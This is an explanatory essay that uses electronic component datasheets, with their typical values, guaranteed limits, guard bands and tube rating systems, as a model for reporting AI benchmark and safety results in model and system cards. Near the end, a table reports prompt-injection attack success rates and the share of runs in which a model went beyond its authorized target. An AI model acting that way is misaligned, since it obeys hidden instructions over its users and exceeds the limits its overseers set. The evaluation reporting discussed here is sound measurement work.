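# Typical and guaranteed values: engineering datasheets as a model for reporting AI benchmark and safety results

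## What do typical, minimum and maximum values mean on a component datasheet?

A component datasheet is a manufacturer's description of how an electronic part behaves, including how much current it draws, how accurate it is and how hot it can run. Its tables list typical values separately from guaranteed limits, which are printed as minimums or maximums. A typical value describes the part's usual performance, which the manufacturer does not guarantee. The manufacturer does guarantee that every unit will meet the minimum and maximum limits. Both kinds of value apply only under stated test conditions, such as a particular temperature and supply voltage.

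AI developers also publish tables of figures about their products, but they mostly give one number per test and don't say whether it is typical or guaranteed. To judge whether they could report a benchmark score the way a chip maker reports a voltage, we first need to know what each datasheet column commits the chip maker to. Even chip makers have no agreed meaning for the "typical" column.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a grading method, that gives a model a score, most often the share of answers it gets right. Software now does much of the grading, often with a second language model as the judge. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, credits this approach with scale and consistency. A safety evaluation tests for dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computers,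 or for unsafe behaviour, such as deceiving a user. Developers report both kinds of result in a model card, which describes a model, or a system card, which also describes the safeguards around it. Companies differ in which they use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google model card for Gemini 3 Pro and an OpenAI system card for GPT-5. The safeguards can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms, one of which has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

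### Reading the table

Most of what a chip maker commits itself to sits in a table headed "Electrical Characteristics". A good specimen is Texas Instruments' *OPAx990* datasheet, which covers a family of operational amplifiers (op amps), general-purpose chips that magnify the difference between two input voltages. Here are a few of its rows, with the conditions put into words:

| Parameter | Test conditions | Min | Typ | Max | Unit |
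|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input offset voltage | 25 °C, inputs at the negative supply voltage | | ±0.3 | ±1.5 | mV |
| Input offset voltage | the same, –40 °C to 125 °C | | | ±1.75 | mV |
| Input offset voltage drift | –40 °C to 125 °C | | ±0.6 | | µV/°C |
| Open-loop voltage gain | 25 °C, 40 V supply, output at least 0.1 V from either supply voltage | 120 | 145 | | dB |
| Supply current per amplifier (dual and quad versions) | 25 °C, no output current | | 120 | 150 | µA |
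| Slew rate (fastest change of output) | 25 °C, 40 V supply, gain of 1, 20 pF load | | 4.5 | | V/µs |

The table gives a limit on the side where the part would be worse for the customer. The gain row has a minimum because more gain is better, and the supply current row has a maximum because less current is better. A blank minimum or maximum cell means that the manufacturer guarantees nothing on that side. The slew rate row has only a typical value, 4.5 V/µs, so a customer who receives an amplifier half that fast has no guaranteed figure to cite in a complaint.

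A line above the table sets default test conditions for every row, including a temperature of 25 °C, a supply between 2.7 V and 40 V, and a load of 10 kΩ, "unless otherwise noted". The conditions column adds to or overrides these defaults for individual rows. Readers need both to interpret the numbers correctly. For example, the ±1.5 mV limit on offset voltage applies when both inputs are at the negative supply voltage. If the inputs are 10 V higher, the designer has to add an allowance from another row, common-mode rejection. On a 40 V supply, Texas Instruments guarantees at least 100 dB of common-mode rejection, which means at most 10 µV of extra offset per volt, or 100 µV for the 10 V difference.

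AI results have similar conditions. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publishing it. The first version said the model had performed best at "max effort" on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. The correct setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a task, was "high effort".

A part can also work under conditions its limits don't cover. In a note to customers, Texas Instruments warns designers not to assume that an op amp meets its specifications across its whole operating range, because the limits apply only under the specified conditions. The OPAx990's output, for example, can swing to within 60 mV of the supply voltage with a 40 V supply and a 10 kΩ load. But its gain of 120 dB, a factor of a million, is guaranteed only when the output is at least 100 mV from the supply voltage. In the last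 40 mV the amplifier still produces an output, but its transistors are close to saturation and the table gives no gain figure.

### Damage limits and operating conditions

Two other tables come before the electrical characteristics, and they set limits on use rather than describe performance. Absolute maximum ratings are damage limits. For the OPAx990, the supply voltage must never exceed 42 V and the surrounding air must stay between –55 °C and 150 °C. Texas Instruments adds that these are stress ratings only and do not imply that the amplifier works at those values. The recommended operating conditions are narrower, at 2.7 V to 40 V and –40 °C to 125 °C. Carter, in *Understanding Op Amp Parameters*, a chapter of a Texas Instruments handbook, explains that the part may perform badly outside the recommended conditions, and that exceeding the absolute maximum may shorten its life.

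So there are three supply-voltage zones. At 30 V, the OPAx990's limits hold. At 41 V, the amplifier should survive, but the datasheet doesn't guarantee its accuracy. At 43 V, it may break, though not necessarily at once. Analog Devices' *Data Sheet Intricacies* (2011) describes an amplifier rated for 6 V. A 30 V supply destroys it almost immediately, while a 7 V supply may do no visible harm for a time but weaken its junctions until it fails.

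Some damage limits depend on conditions in the circuit. The OPAx990's input voltage may go no more than 0.5 V above the positive supply voltage, unless the circuit limits the input current to 10 mA. If a sensor powers up before the amplifier does, the amplifier's supply is still at zero, so an ordinary 2 V signal exceeds the rating. These limits apply at every instant, but Bryant, a former applications engineer at Analog Devices, complains in the essay *RTFDS* that customers read them as if they described only the steady state.

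An absolute maximum is an instruction to the customer about how to treat the part, whereas a maximum in the electrical characteristics is the manufacturer's promise about how the part will behave if the customer follows the instructions.

### One amplifier, two kinds of figure

An op amp magnifies the difference between the voltages at its two inputs. Slight mismatches between its transistors act like a small extra voltage at one input, called the offset voltage, which the amplifier magnifies along with the signal. The offset differs from unit to unit. Texas Instruments' histogram of offsets from 15,526 OPAx990 amplifiers is roughly bell-shaped and centred on zero.

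In the same datasheet, Texas Instruments (2019) explains how the printed figures relate to that curve. The typical offset, 300 µV, is the mean plus one standard deviation (σ, a measure of spread). On a bell curve, this means about 68% of OPAx990 amplifiers should have an offset between –300 µV and +300 µV, and nearly a third should be worse than "typical". About one unit in 15,873 falls outside four standard deviations, or ±1.2 mV. The printed maximum, 1.5 mV, is at five standard deviations, and the curve predicts that about one unit in 1.7 million will fall outside that range.

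Texas Instruments removes those units from production, even though they are rare. The bell curve alone supports only a forecast that a small share of units will miss the limit, and that forecast depends on the curve keeping its shape far out in the tails. Because the company removes those units, the limit is a commitment to the buyer about every amplifier sold, whatever the shape of the curve.

An amplifier circuit magnifies the difference between the typical and maximum offset. Suppose a designer uses the amplifier at a gain of 100 to turn a sensor signal of up to 10 mV into an output of up to 1 V. The amplifier also multiplies its own offset by 100, so a typical offset of 300 µV becomes 30 mV at the output, an error of 3% of full scale. The maximum offset becomes 150 mV, or 15%. If the designer builds 10,000 of these circuits and allows for an error of only 3%, about 3,200 of them will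 exceed it at room temperature. An allowance of 15% covers the amplifier's offset in all of them. A product that has to work anywhere from –40 °C to 125 °C needs an allowance of 175 mV, based on the second row of the table.

Offset drift, the change in offset per degree, has a typical value of 0.6 µV/°C but no maximum. For such parameters, Texas Instruments suggests that the designer choose a multiple of the standard deviation and treat it as the worst case. Six standard deviations gives 3.6 µV/°C, which about one unit in 500 million would exceed if drift follows a bell curve.

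The missing maximum for drift matters when the designer calibrates the circuit; without calibration, the ±1.75 mV limit already caps the offset over the whole temperature range. If each finished circuit measures its own offset at 25 °C and subtracts it, then warms to 125 °C, the remaining error is the drift over 100 degrees. Based on the typical figure, the drift is 60 µV, or 6 mV at the output. The six-sigma estimate is 36 mV at the output. The guaranteed limits allow far more: an amplifier could have an offset of –1.5 mV at 25 °C and +1.75 mV at 125 °C and still meet both, a shift of 3.25 mV, or 325 mV at the output. No designer expects a shift that large, but the guarantee only rules out errors above 325 mV, and the much more useful 36 mV figure is an estimate.

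The six-sigma estimate is also fairly fragile, because the drift histogram rests on 190 amplifiers. In a sample of that size from a bell curve, the most extreme unit would usually lie a little under three standard deviations from the mean, so nobody has observed the region that the six-sigma figure describes. Texas Instruments cautions that manufacturing changes can move both the mean and the spread over time, and that it cannot assure a device's performance without a figure in the minimum or maximum column.

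The feature list on the datasheet's first page gives the offset as ±300 µV without a label, and "typ" appears only in the description further down. The list's figures for drift, noise, bandwidth, slew rate and supply current also come from the typical column.

### What "typical" means

Bryant writes that the meaning of minimum and maximum is clear and well understood. "Typical" is open to many interpretations, and Texas Instruments alone has given several. Its OPAx990 datasheet uses the mean for properties that naturally have a non-zero mean, such as bandwidth, and the mean plus one standard deviation for properties that centre on zero, such as offset. In 2013 an engineer asked the support desks of several chip makers what the word meant and published the replies in *Typically Typical*. Texas Instruments answered that it took the mode, the most common value, from tests on several production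 lots. Energy Micro said it used the mean of the devices it had measured, and Microchip said it used the average of its characterization data, the measurements a maker takes when it first studies a part. Freescale described a value "representative" of the part in normal use and gave an example with a minimum of 10 µA, a typical value of 70 µA and a maximum of 130 µA. NXP replied that it had not seen a universal definition.

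Makers of measuring instruments tend to define "typical" by the share of units that reach the stated performance. On some datasheets, Keysight defines typical performance as what 80% of units exhibit, with 95% confidence, at about 25 °C. On another, it uses 80% of units with 90% confidence, over 20 °C to 30 °C. On yet another, it promises that at least 80% of products will meet the typical value and gives no confidence level. NI's *PXIe-6341 Specifications* (2019), for a data-acquisition module, defines a typical specification as performance that a majority of units meet.

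The choice of definition moves the number a good deal. Take the OPAx990's offset as a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 300 µV, and apply each definition to it:

| Definition of "typical" | Who uses or proposes it | Resulting typical offset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Energy Micro and Microchip, in *Typically Typical* | 0 |
| Met by a majority of units | NI | about 200 µV |
| Mean of the values with their signs removed | Bryant, for offset voltage | about 240 µV |
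| Mean plus one standard deviation | Texas Instruments | 300 µV |
| Met by 80% of units | Keysight | about 385 µV |

A buyer who compared two amplifiers on their typical offsets could choose the worse one because its maker used a more flattering definition of "typical". Keysight's first wording is the most useful of these. It specifies a share of the population, a level of confidence and a temperature, which is the form of a statistical tolerance interval. A customer with enough units could check such a claim, but no test could disprove the claim that a value is "representative".

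Analog Devices' *Typically Testing "Typical" in a Typical Manner* (2015) says that "typical" on a chip datasheet means "NOT TESTED". This label doesn't explain how the company calculated the figure. The article argues that a typical value describes a population, as average height does, and can't be established by measuring one member. A test station on a production line can reject a chip for exceeding 1.5 mV, but not for being untypical.

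Sorting can make the typical value even less representative of the parts on sale. Bryant imagines a device sold in three grades, accurate to 1%, 2% and 5%. If customers mostly want the cheapest grade and the factory makes mostly good parts, it will fill the cheap orders with parts that would have passed as the best. If demand for the better grades is high and their specification is hard to meet, the factory will pick those parts out first, leaving a gap in the middle of the 5% grade's distribution, with no parts accurate to better than 2%. A typical value calculated before sorting would then describe parts that buyers of the 5% grade can't receive, but the 5% limit holds in both cases.

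A designer also can't infer the typical value from the maximum, because manufacturers set maximums at different multiples of the standard deviation. Michael Steffes, who contributed to more than 150 high-speed amplifiers, explains in Electronic Design's *Why are Specification and Characterizations for Op Amps and FDAs Different* (2023) that printing one standard deviation as the typical offset is an informal industry practice, and that maximum values are extremely inconsistent. Steffes set them at 3.5 standard deviations and accepted that about 0.04% of units would fail, while other product groups allow more than eight. For the OPAx990, multiples from 3.5 to eight would put the maximum anywhere from 1.05 mV to 2.4 mV for the same amplifiers. The multiple varies even within Texas Instruments. Carter gives six standard deviations as the company's practice, but the OPAx990's offset limit is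 at five.

Steffes also notes that no reference document from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, specifies how companies must produce such figures. NIST has, however, drafted a set of practices for AI in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments until March 31, 2026 and described consistent practice in the field as only beginning to emerge.

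### Designing to the limits

Engineers teach each other to ignore the typical column and design for the worst case that the limits allow. *Typically Typical* passes on this rule from a mentor and ends, "If a spec isn't guaranteed, it's not a spec, it's an aspiration." The rule matters most in mass production, because nobody can pick out good components and adjust the circuit by hand for a hundred thousand units. Analog Devices' *The Dangers of Rounded Numbers, Typical Specifications, and Simulations* quotes an analog engineer's remark that "You can make one of any circuit work", by which he meant that someone building a single unit can do both.

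Following the rule can mean rejecting a part that would very likely have worked. In an example from the same 2013 column, the engineer was considering a part for a product that would only be used at room temperature. The part's sleep current had a typical value of 0.01 µA at 25 °C and a maximum of 2 µA at 85 °C. The manufacturer guaranteed no limit at room temperature, so the engineer had to rely on the 85 °C maximum, which was 200 times the typical value and ruled the part out.

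Engineers do depart from the rule. The columnist has done so when other data were available or when the application could tolerate a wide spread. Often engineers have no choice, because testing a limit on every unit costs money, so manufacturers leave many limits out. Steffes reports that manufacturers extremely rarely test offset drift on every unit, and that figures for performance with fast-changing signals, such as bandwidth and distortion, usually come from simulation and a single early batch.

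In those cases the designer takes the typical value and adds a margin, based on what engineers know about why the property varies. Texas Instruments offers some guidelines for op amps. Bandwidth depends mainly on one internal current and some on-chip capacitors, and may vary by about 20% either way. Noise at higher frequencies varies by only about 10%, because it depends on the square root of a current. Low-frequency noise is much less predictable and can range over a factor of three.

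For the circuit with a gain of 100, the OPAx990's typical gain-bandwidth product of 1.1 MHz gives a usable bandwidth of about 11 kHz, or 8.8 kHz after subtracting a 20% margin. If the sensor's signal never exceeds 1 kHz, the lack of a guaranteed minimum hardly matters. If it reaches 9 kHz, the designer should choose a faster amplifier or measure the bandwidth of every finished unit. Texas Instruments adds that the margin needed depends partly on that final testing and partly on what happens if a unit falls slightly short of the required bandwidth.

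## What allows a manufacturer to guarantee a limit?

When a datasheet gives a limit for a property, the manufacturer has already added the margin that a circuit designer would otherwise have to add to the typical value. The factory passes or fails units against a stricter limit than the one it prints. The difference between the two limits, called the guard band, allows for anything that could make a unit perform worse in a customer's hands than it seemed to on the test bench.

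Keysight's *Specifications Guidelines* explains how the company derives one limit from the other. The method comes from a 1988 Hewlett-Packard Journal article by Sherry Read and Timothy Read, which describes how Hewlett-Packard set the specifications of many of its products.

### From the spread of units to the printed limit

Engineers first measure each unit in a pilot batch, estimate how much the units differ, and set the factory's pass limit far enough from the average that nearly all future units should pass. They then add the guard band to get the specification, which is Keysight's word for a guaranteed limit. A unit that fails the factory test goes back for repair and retesting.

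The guard band has three main parts:

- Measurement uncertainty is the possible error of the test equipment, which can make a unit just outside the pass limit seem to be just inside it.
- The environmental allowance covers the difference between the factory and the places where customers use the product. Keysight usually tests at about 25 °C with hardly any vibration or electrical interference, but it guarantees some instruments from 0 °C to 55 °C.
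- Drift is the change in a unit's performance between one calibration and the next.

Keysight usually estimates the environmental allowance and drift from measurements during development, and sometimes calculates them from data on the components and materials. It can choose to add a further margin, but this is usually zero.

Here is an invented example. A company plans to sell a voltmeter and measures ten pilot units at 25 °C. Their errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 µV. If the errors follow a bell curve and the 10 µV is exactly right, 95% of units will be within two standard deviations, or ±20 µV. But ten units give only a rough estimate of the spread. To cover at least 95% of future units with 95% confidence, the Reads use 3.4 standard deviations for a sample of ten. The resulting tolerance interval gives a pass limit of ±34 µV, and the company then adds the guard band:

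| Component (invented figures) | Size | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pass limit at 25 °C | 34 µV | 34 µV |
| Measurement uncertainty | 6 µV | 40 µV |
| Largest change between 0 °C and 55 °C | 15 µV | 55 µV |
| Drift over a year between calibrations | 10 µV | 65 µV |

The company prints a limit of ±65 µV. The worst unit that could pass has a true error of 40 µV, which the test equipment reads as 34 µV. At 55 °C the error grows to 55 µV, and after a year it reaches 65 µV, which just meets the specification.

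The Reads' own formula gives a slightly tighter limit. They square the unit spread and the measurement uncertainty, add the squares and take the square root, because the two are unlikely to be at their worst in the same unit. In the example, this reduces the first 40 µV to 34.5 µV and the printed limit to about ±60 µV. The worst unit described above would exceed that limit, so a company that prints ±60 µV accepts a small risk of selling one like it.

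The pass limit determines how many units the factory rejects, while the guard band ensures that the units that pass meet the guaranteed limit. Suppose the pilot batch was misleading and the true standard deviation is 15 µV. About 2.3% of units will then fail the factory test, instead of 0.07%, and the company will lose money. But a unit that passes will still meet ±65 µV, because the guard band doesn't depend on how many units lie near the limit. Keysight can therefore say that its specifications don't imply any particular statistical distribution. The guard band only works for properties that the factory measures on every unit.

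The gap between usual and guaranteed performance can be wide. In its *N9032B PXA Signal Analyzer Measurement Application Specifications* (2022), Keysight expects the error in one radio power measurement to be within ±0.20 dB in 95% of cases but guarantees only ±0.74 dB, both at 20 °C to 30 °C. The guarantee also requires the user to leave the analyzer in its surroundings for two hours before turning it on, and then to let it run for at least 30 minutes.

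### What a tighter limit costs

The voltmeter company could advertise a better product simply by rejecting more units. The figures below assume a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 µV, and keep the guard band at 31 µV:

| Pass limit | Printed limit | Units that fail, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ±40 µV | ±71 µV | fewer than 1 |
| ±34 µV | ±65 µV | 7 |
| ±20 µV | ±51 µV | 455 |
| ±10 µV | ±41 µV | 3,173 |

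Tightening the factory test limit from ±34 µV to ±10 µV means rejecting nearly a third of production, yet it improves the printed limit by only 37% because the guard band stays the same. To improve it much further, the company would need more accurate test equipment or a design less sensitive to temperature and age.

The Reads point out that a limit that undersells the product helps competitors who describe theirs more realistically, while an over-ambitious one raises manufacturing costs and may disappoint customers. They leave much of the final decision to business considerations. According to Steffes in Electronic Design, a chip company's test engineer has an incentive to let every unit pass, and the marketing engineer has to resist. As an example of a loose limit, one recent amplifier has a tested offset limit ten standard deviations from the average. Limits that loose also make the test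 worse at catching faults, and Steffes wonders whether amplifiers that pass so far from the average are actually defective.

### Guarantees without a test on every unit

Screening, or testing each unit and rejecting those outside the limits, supports a guarantee most directly. It's also expensive, so manufacturers limit its use. In Texas Instruments' 2016 datasheet for another amplifier, the THS4552, a letter beside each row shows what supports the figure. "A" means the company tests every unit at about 25 °C. "B" means it doesn't test the property in production and has set the limit from simulation and early measurements. "C" marks typical values, given only for information.

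The THS4552's offset has an A-level limit of ±175 µV at 25 °C and a B-level limit of –295 µV to +375 µV between –40 °C and 125 °C. The +375 µV figure is the 175 µV limit at 25 °C plus the 200 µV added by 100 degrees of warming at the maximum drift of 2 µV per degree. Texas Instruments set that maximum at four standard deviations from the mean of the devices it measured, so if drift follows a bell curve, about one unit in 16,000 would drift faster. Such a unit would exceed 375 µV only if its offset at 25 °C were also close to the 175 µV limit.

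A manufacturer may guarantee a looser limit when it doesn't test every unit. Texas Instruments' *LM35* (1999) datasheet, for a temperature sensor, has separate columns for "tested limits" and "design limits". The company guarantees both but tests every unit only against the tested limits. Two versions of the sensor, the LM35A and the LM35CA, have the same typical error of 0.4 °C at their lowest rated temperatures. Texas Instruments tests every LM35A at –55 °C and guarantees it to within 1 °C. It doesn't test every LM35CA at –40 °C and guarantees it only to within 1.5 °C there, although –40 °C is a milder condition.

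Testing a sample costs less than testing every unit. Maxim, a chip maker, inspected outgoing chips under a US military sampling plan and reported fewer than 50 defects per million. A sample can reveal a bad batch, but it will usually miss a single bad unit in an otherwise good batch. Some customers need more extensive testing. According to Texas Instruments' *TLC2654, TLC2654A* (1999) datasheet, the company does not necessarily test all parameters in ordinary production, but it normally does so for chips that comply with a particular US military specification.

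One test can also stand in for another. Comlinear, which made the first current-feedback amplifiers, used to measure how each amplifier handled fast-changing signals. Steffes recalls that engineers dropped this more expensive test after realizing that parts that passed a demanding set of steady-voltage tests also handled fast signals well. This kind of inference is safe as long as the same transistors and currents determine both results. If a design change broke that connection, units could pass the steady-voltage tests and still handle fast signals poorly.

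### Guaranteed by design

A limit that is "guaranteed by design" rests on how the product is built rather than on testing every unit. Analog Devices quotes a common datasheet note under which the manufacturer tests every device at 25 °C and guarantees the rest of the temperature range by design. Before production, designers simulate the circuit at the "corners" of what the factory might produce. The most extreme corners are a hot chip with fast transistors and a cold chip with slow ones. If the circuit works at the corners, the designers expect it to work in the middle. They also leave ample room between the simulated results and the printed limits. This only helps with properties that the datasheet specifies, because designers can't optimize everything, and Analog Devices warns that they will not address the rest.

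A room-temperature test can support a limit at 125 °C because temperature is a single quantity and a transistor's properties mostly change smoothly with it. An amplifier that performs well at –40 °C, 25 °C and 125 °C is very unlikely to perform very differently at 60 °C. Units of the same design also tend to change with temperature for the same physical reasons. Steffes notes that an amplifier's offset drift is often proportional to its offset at room temperature. Engineers can therefore take units whose offset is at the edge of the room-temperature limit, heat and cool them on the bench, and estimate the worst drift a passing unit will have.

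Where behaviour changes within the range, manufacturers can print separate limits for different parts of it. One of Analog Devices' examples is a chip that converts 65,536 digital codes into voltages. Its output is less linear near zero volts, so the company allows an error of ten steps for the lowest 2,047 codes and eight steps above them.

Manufacturers can even use physical laws to justify claims about conditions that nobody has tested for long. To estimate how often its chips fail, Maxim ran 80 of them at 135 °C for 192 hours, with no failures. It used a standard formula for the effect of heat on failures to convert each hour at 135 °C into 4,389 hours at 25 °C. The test therefore counted as about 96 years of use at 25 °C for each chip, and Maxim calculated a failure rate of no more than about 14 per billion hours, with 60% confidence. The result depends heavily on how strongly heat speeds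 up the failure, a constant in the formula that Maxim assumed rather than measured in this test.

### When the factory changes

Evidence from a pilot batch is useful only if the factory keeps making the same thing. The Reads say their method predicts future production "assuming a stable manufacturing process". Real processes shift over time, and the six-sigma convention allows for this.

Bill Smith developed six sigma at Motorola in 1986 as a set of practices for reducing defects. The name refers to a process whose average is six standard deviations from the nearest limit. If the process followed a bell curve and never changed, about one unit in a billion would fall beyond that limit. In practice, processes do worse over the long term, as Analog Devices explains, because the average moves, the spread grows, or both. The convention therefore subtracts 1.5 standard deviations, which leaves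 4.5 and raises the expected defect rate more than 3,000-fold, to 3.4 per million. The 1.5 is a rule of thumb drawn from experience, and no theory predicts that a given factory's process will shift by that amount rather than by 0.5 or 3. This shift is also different from the drift that the guard band allows for, which is a change in one unit after the factory has tested it.

Screening determines whether the manufacturer or the customer bears the loss from such a shift. The OPAx990's offset limit is at five standard deviations, so a 1.5-sigma shift would raise the share of amplifiers beyond it from one in 1.7 million to about one in 4,300. Texas Instruments would catch these amplifiers at the factory and lose the sales. For a property it doesn't test, units beyond the limit would reach customers.

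Some customers, including car makers, want evidence of stability before they buy. A qualification plan for automotive chips from the chip maker onsemi includes measurements at cold, room and hot temperatures. The average has to be more than five standard deviations from the nearest limit.

Even a stable process can produce a broken unit. *Statistical guidance for setting product specification limits* (Hund, Campbell and Newcomer, 2017) shows how to choose test limits so that a passing unit will very probably meet its requirements, unless it has a defect that the test can't detect. A bell curve describes ordinary variation between sound units, and is little help in predicting how a unit with a hidden fault will perform.

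### Three ways to divide responsibility

The manufacturer also has to decide how much to allow for differences in the customer's equipment and surroundings. Makers of vacuum tubes, the amplifying devices that transistors later replaced, used three rating systems that made different allowances. Like the absolute maximum ratings of a modern chip, tube ratings were limits on use, such as the highest voltage or temperature at which a tube would last. The same tube could have different ratings under different systems. Tube CAD Journal (2000) gives the example of the 6CB6, a television tube whose ratings went up by exactly 10% when later manuals moved it to a different system.

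Sylvania's *Application Notes* (1960), from an American tube maker, compares the three systems. Two of them refer to a "bogey" tube, which has the published average characteristics:

| Rating system | The designer must stay within the rating with | Who answers for variation in the tube | Who answers for variation in equipment and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-maximum | any tube, in the worst probable conditions | Equipment maker | Equipment maker |
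| Design-centre | a bogey tube, in normal conditions | Tube maker | Tube maker |
| Design-maximum | a bogey tube, in the worst probable conditions | Tube maker | Equipment maker |

The absolute-maximum system dates from the days of battery radios, when the supply voltage could fall below its stated value but never rise above it. GE (1951) told designers to choose an average working value low enough that the equipment would never exceed the rating. According to Tube CAD Journal, American designers stopped leaving this margin once radios ran from the mains. They would run a tube rated at 135 V at exactly 135 V when the wall socket supplied its nominal 115 V. If the mains rose by 10%, which was common, the tube received almost 149 V. Variation in other components made the problem worse, and the radios were unreliable.

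The Radio Manufacturers Association responded with the design-centre system, which American makers used for new consumer tubes from 1939. Tube makers lowered the ratings enough to cover normal variation, so designers only had to check a bogey tube under normal conditions. Mullard (1960), a British tube maker, accepted responsibility for random variation in mains voltage, components and signals, but not for gross maladjustment of the controls or for step changes such as tuning from a weak station to a strong one.

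Later, engineers put tubes to many more uses, and tube makers could no longer assume they knew what normal equipment was like. ECIA's *Design-Maximum Rating System for Electron Tubes* (1981), first published in 1962, says that this growth in uses had made the faults of the two older rating systems much worse. Sylvania blamed an "illogical division of responsibility". In its tests of television sets, two models with tubes of essentially the same quality survived at very different rates, mainly because the customers who designed the sets had used the tubes differently.

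The design-maximum system, introduced in 1957, makes each company responsible for the variation it knows best. The tube maker allows for differences between tubes. The television designer fits bogey tubes, raises the mains supply to 129 V, works out the worst probable combination of components and control settings, and checks that every tube stays within its ratings.

In the same year, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) decided to standardize all three systems. It worked from a US draft, and 14 countries voted for the resulting standard, *Rating systems for electronic tubes and valves and analogous semiconductor devices* (1961), now numbered IEC 60134. Most national committees wanted it to cover semiconductors as well as tubes. According to a summary from VDE Verlag, a standards publisher, the standard is meant to improve understanding of the systems, especially of how they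 divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the circuit designer.

### Preconditions for a guarantee

An AI developer who wanted to guarantee a figure would need what these manufacturers have:

1. A defined population. The manufacturer has to know which units the limit covers, or it can't tell whether a pilot batch represents them.
2. A stable process. If the factory changes the product, measurements of earlier units may say nothing about the new ones.
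3. A bounded and measurable set of conditions. A customer with a thermometer can tell whether a part is inside its temperature range, and so can the manufacturer if there is a dispute.
4. Known behaviour between test points. Without it, the manufacturer could guarantee only the exact conditions it had tested.
5. A way to reject failures. Without one, the manufacturer can predict how many units will miss the limit, but it can't keep them from reaching customers.

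## What do model cards and system cards say about their figures today?

Two papers from 2018 shaped how AI researchers document their data and models. Both cite the datasheets of electronic components as a precedent, but they adopted the test conditions without the guaranteed limits.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset used to train or test a model should come with a datasheet. The paper compares bias in a dataset to a faulty capacitor, because the effects of either can spread through a whole system. It describes a component datasheet as covering operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, but doesn't mention that the manufacturer guarantees only some of the values.

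The dataset datasheet proposed by Gebru and colleagues is a list of questions about why someone created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and what people should use it for. One question covers errors and noise but requires only a description, so a creator could reply that some labels are wrong without committing to a maximum such as 2%. Another covers guarantees, but only that outside material the dataset relies on, such as tweets, will stay available and unchanged. Gebru and colleagues add that a datasheet isn't meant as "verification or proof" of a dataset's composition. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with regulations with questions about the relevant facts.

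*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) keeps more of the original component datasheet. It proposes a record of one or two pages for each trained model, and cites component datasheets as a precedent for describing performance under different test conditions. It recommends breaking results down by the people, equipment and surroundings involved. Face detectors, for instance, often do worse in dim light or humid air, so users would benefit from separate figures for different light and humidity levels. The paper also recommends that developers explain how they calculated each figure (as an average of five runs, for example) and give confidence intervals where possible. Its section on unsuitable uses draws on the disclaimers in electronic datasheets.

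"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card gives four error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals, all at the same decision threshold. The program's "smiling" labels are wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also lists camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that could matter, but it gives no figures for them because the public dataset had no labels for them.

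A confidence interval commits the developer to much less than a pair of guaranteed limits would. Suppose a smile detector misses 10% of smiles in a test, with an interval of 9% to 11%. The interval accounts only for the limited number of test photographs. A customer with a dimly lit shop might find that the program misses 20%, and the developer's figures would still be correct. By contrast, if a customer measures an offset of 2 mV on an OPAx990 under the stated conditions, the part is outside the manufacturer's guaranteed limits.

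Mitchell and colleagues doubted that model cards could soon be standardized enough to prevent misleading results, and they admitted that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. Developers didn't always follow the advice on conditions. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of about 32,000 model cards, found that they tended to report one aggregate figure for a whole test set. It also found that 11.6% of the completed limitations sections included a disclaimer, often that the model was "not intended for production".

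*EvalCards* (2025), a proposed standard form for reporting test results, points out that the original model card guidance predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. A smile detector has one task and a fairly short list of conditions, but a general-purpose model may write both software and legal letters, so its developer has to choose which of thousands of possible conditions to test.

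### Figures in current cards

Today's system cards are far longer than the one or two pages Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages, according to Digital Applied (2026), a firm that summarized it for engineering teams. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that much of a card has to be there "in case something goes wrong". Many customers will see only the few figures that reach an announcement or a summary.

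The table below has one capability figure and one safety figure from each of two developers, with the conditions that appear beside them. The Anthropic figures come from Digital Applied's summary. The OpenAI figures come from the company's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

| Model and test | Result | Conditions beside the figure |
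|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Agents' Last Exam (multistep professional work) | 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 | 5% of Fable 5.2's cost; Fable 5.2's results leave out nine tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra on a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target | 0%, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol ran without production safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 on FrontierCode Diamond (coding) | 29.3%, against 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 | None |
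| Claude Fable 5 facing prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) while coding | 0.41% attack success, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario |

All four figures are given for a named model version and compared with another. None has a harness, a grader or an error bar beside it, and none is labelled as typical or guaranteed. Some of those details may be in the full cards, but a customer would have to know they matter and search for them. A component datasheet puts the equivalent details in the same row as the number.

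Comparisons are useful for choosing between two models but not for deciding how much error to allow for. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, some from real use and some from people trying to provoke bad behaviour. That could be true of a model that fails 1% of the time or 30%. Similarly, a designer who knew only that this year's amplifier had less offset than last year's couldn't calculate the output error.

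The conditions behind a score can affect even a comparison between models. Fable 5.2's results on Agents' Last Exam exclude nine tasks because a fallback model handled them. Suppose a hypothetical exam had 100 tasks, and Fable 5.2 scored 50% on the 91 that counted while Astra scored 55.5%, a lead of 5.5 points. If Fable 5.2 had failed all nine excluded tasks, counting them would lower its score to 45.5% and widen Astra's lead to 10 points. If it had solved them all, the lead would shrink to one point.

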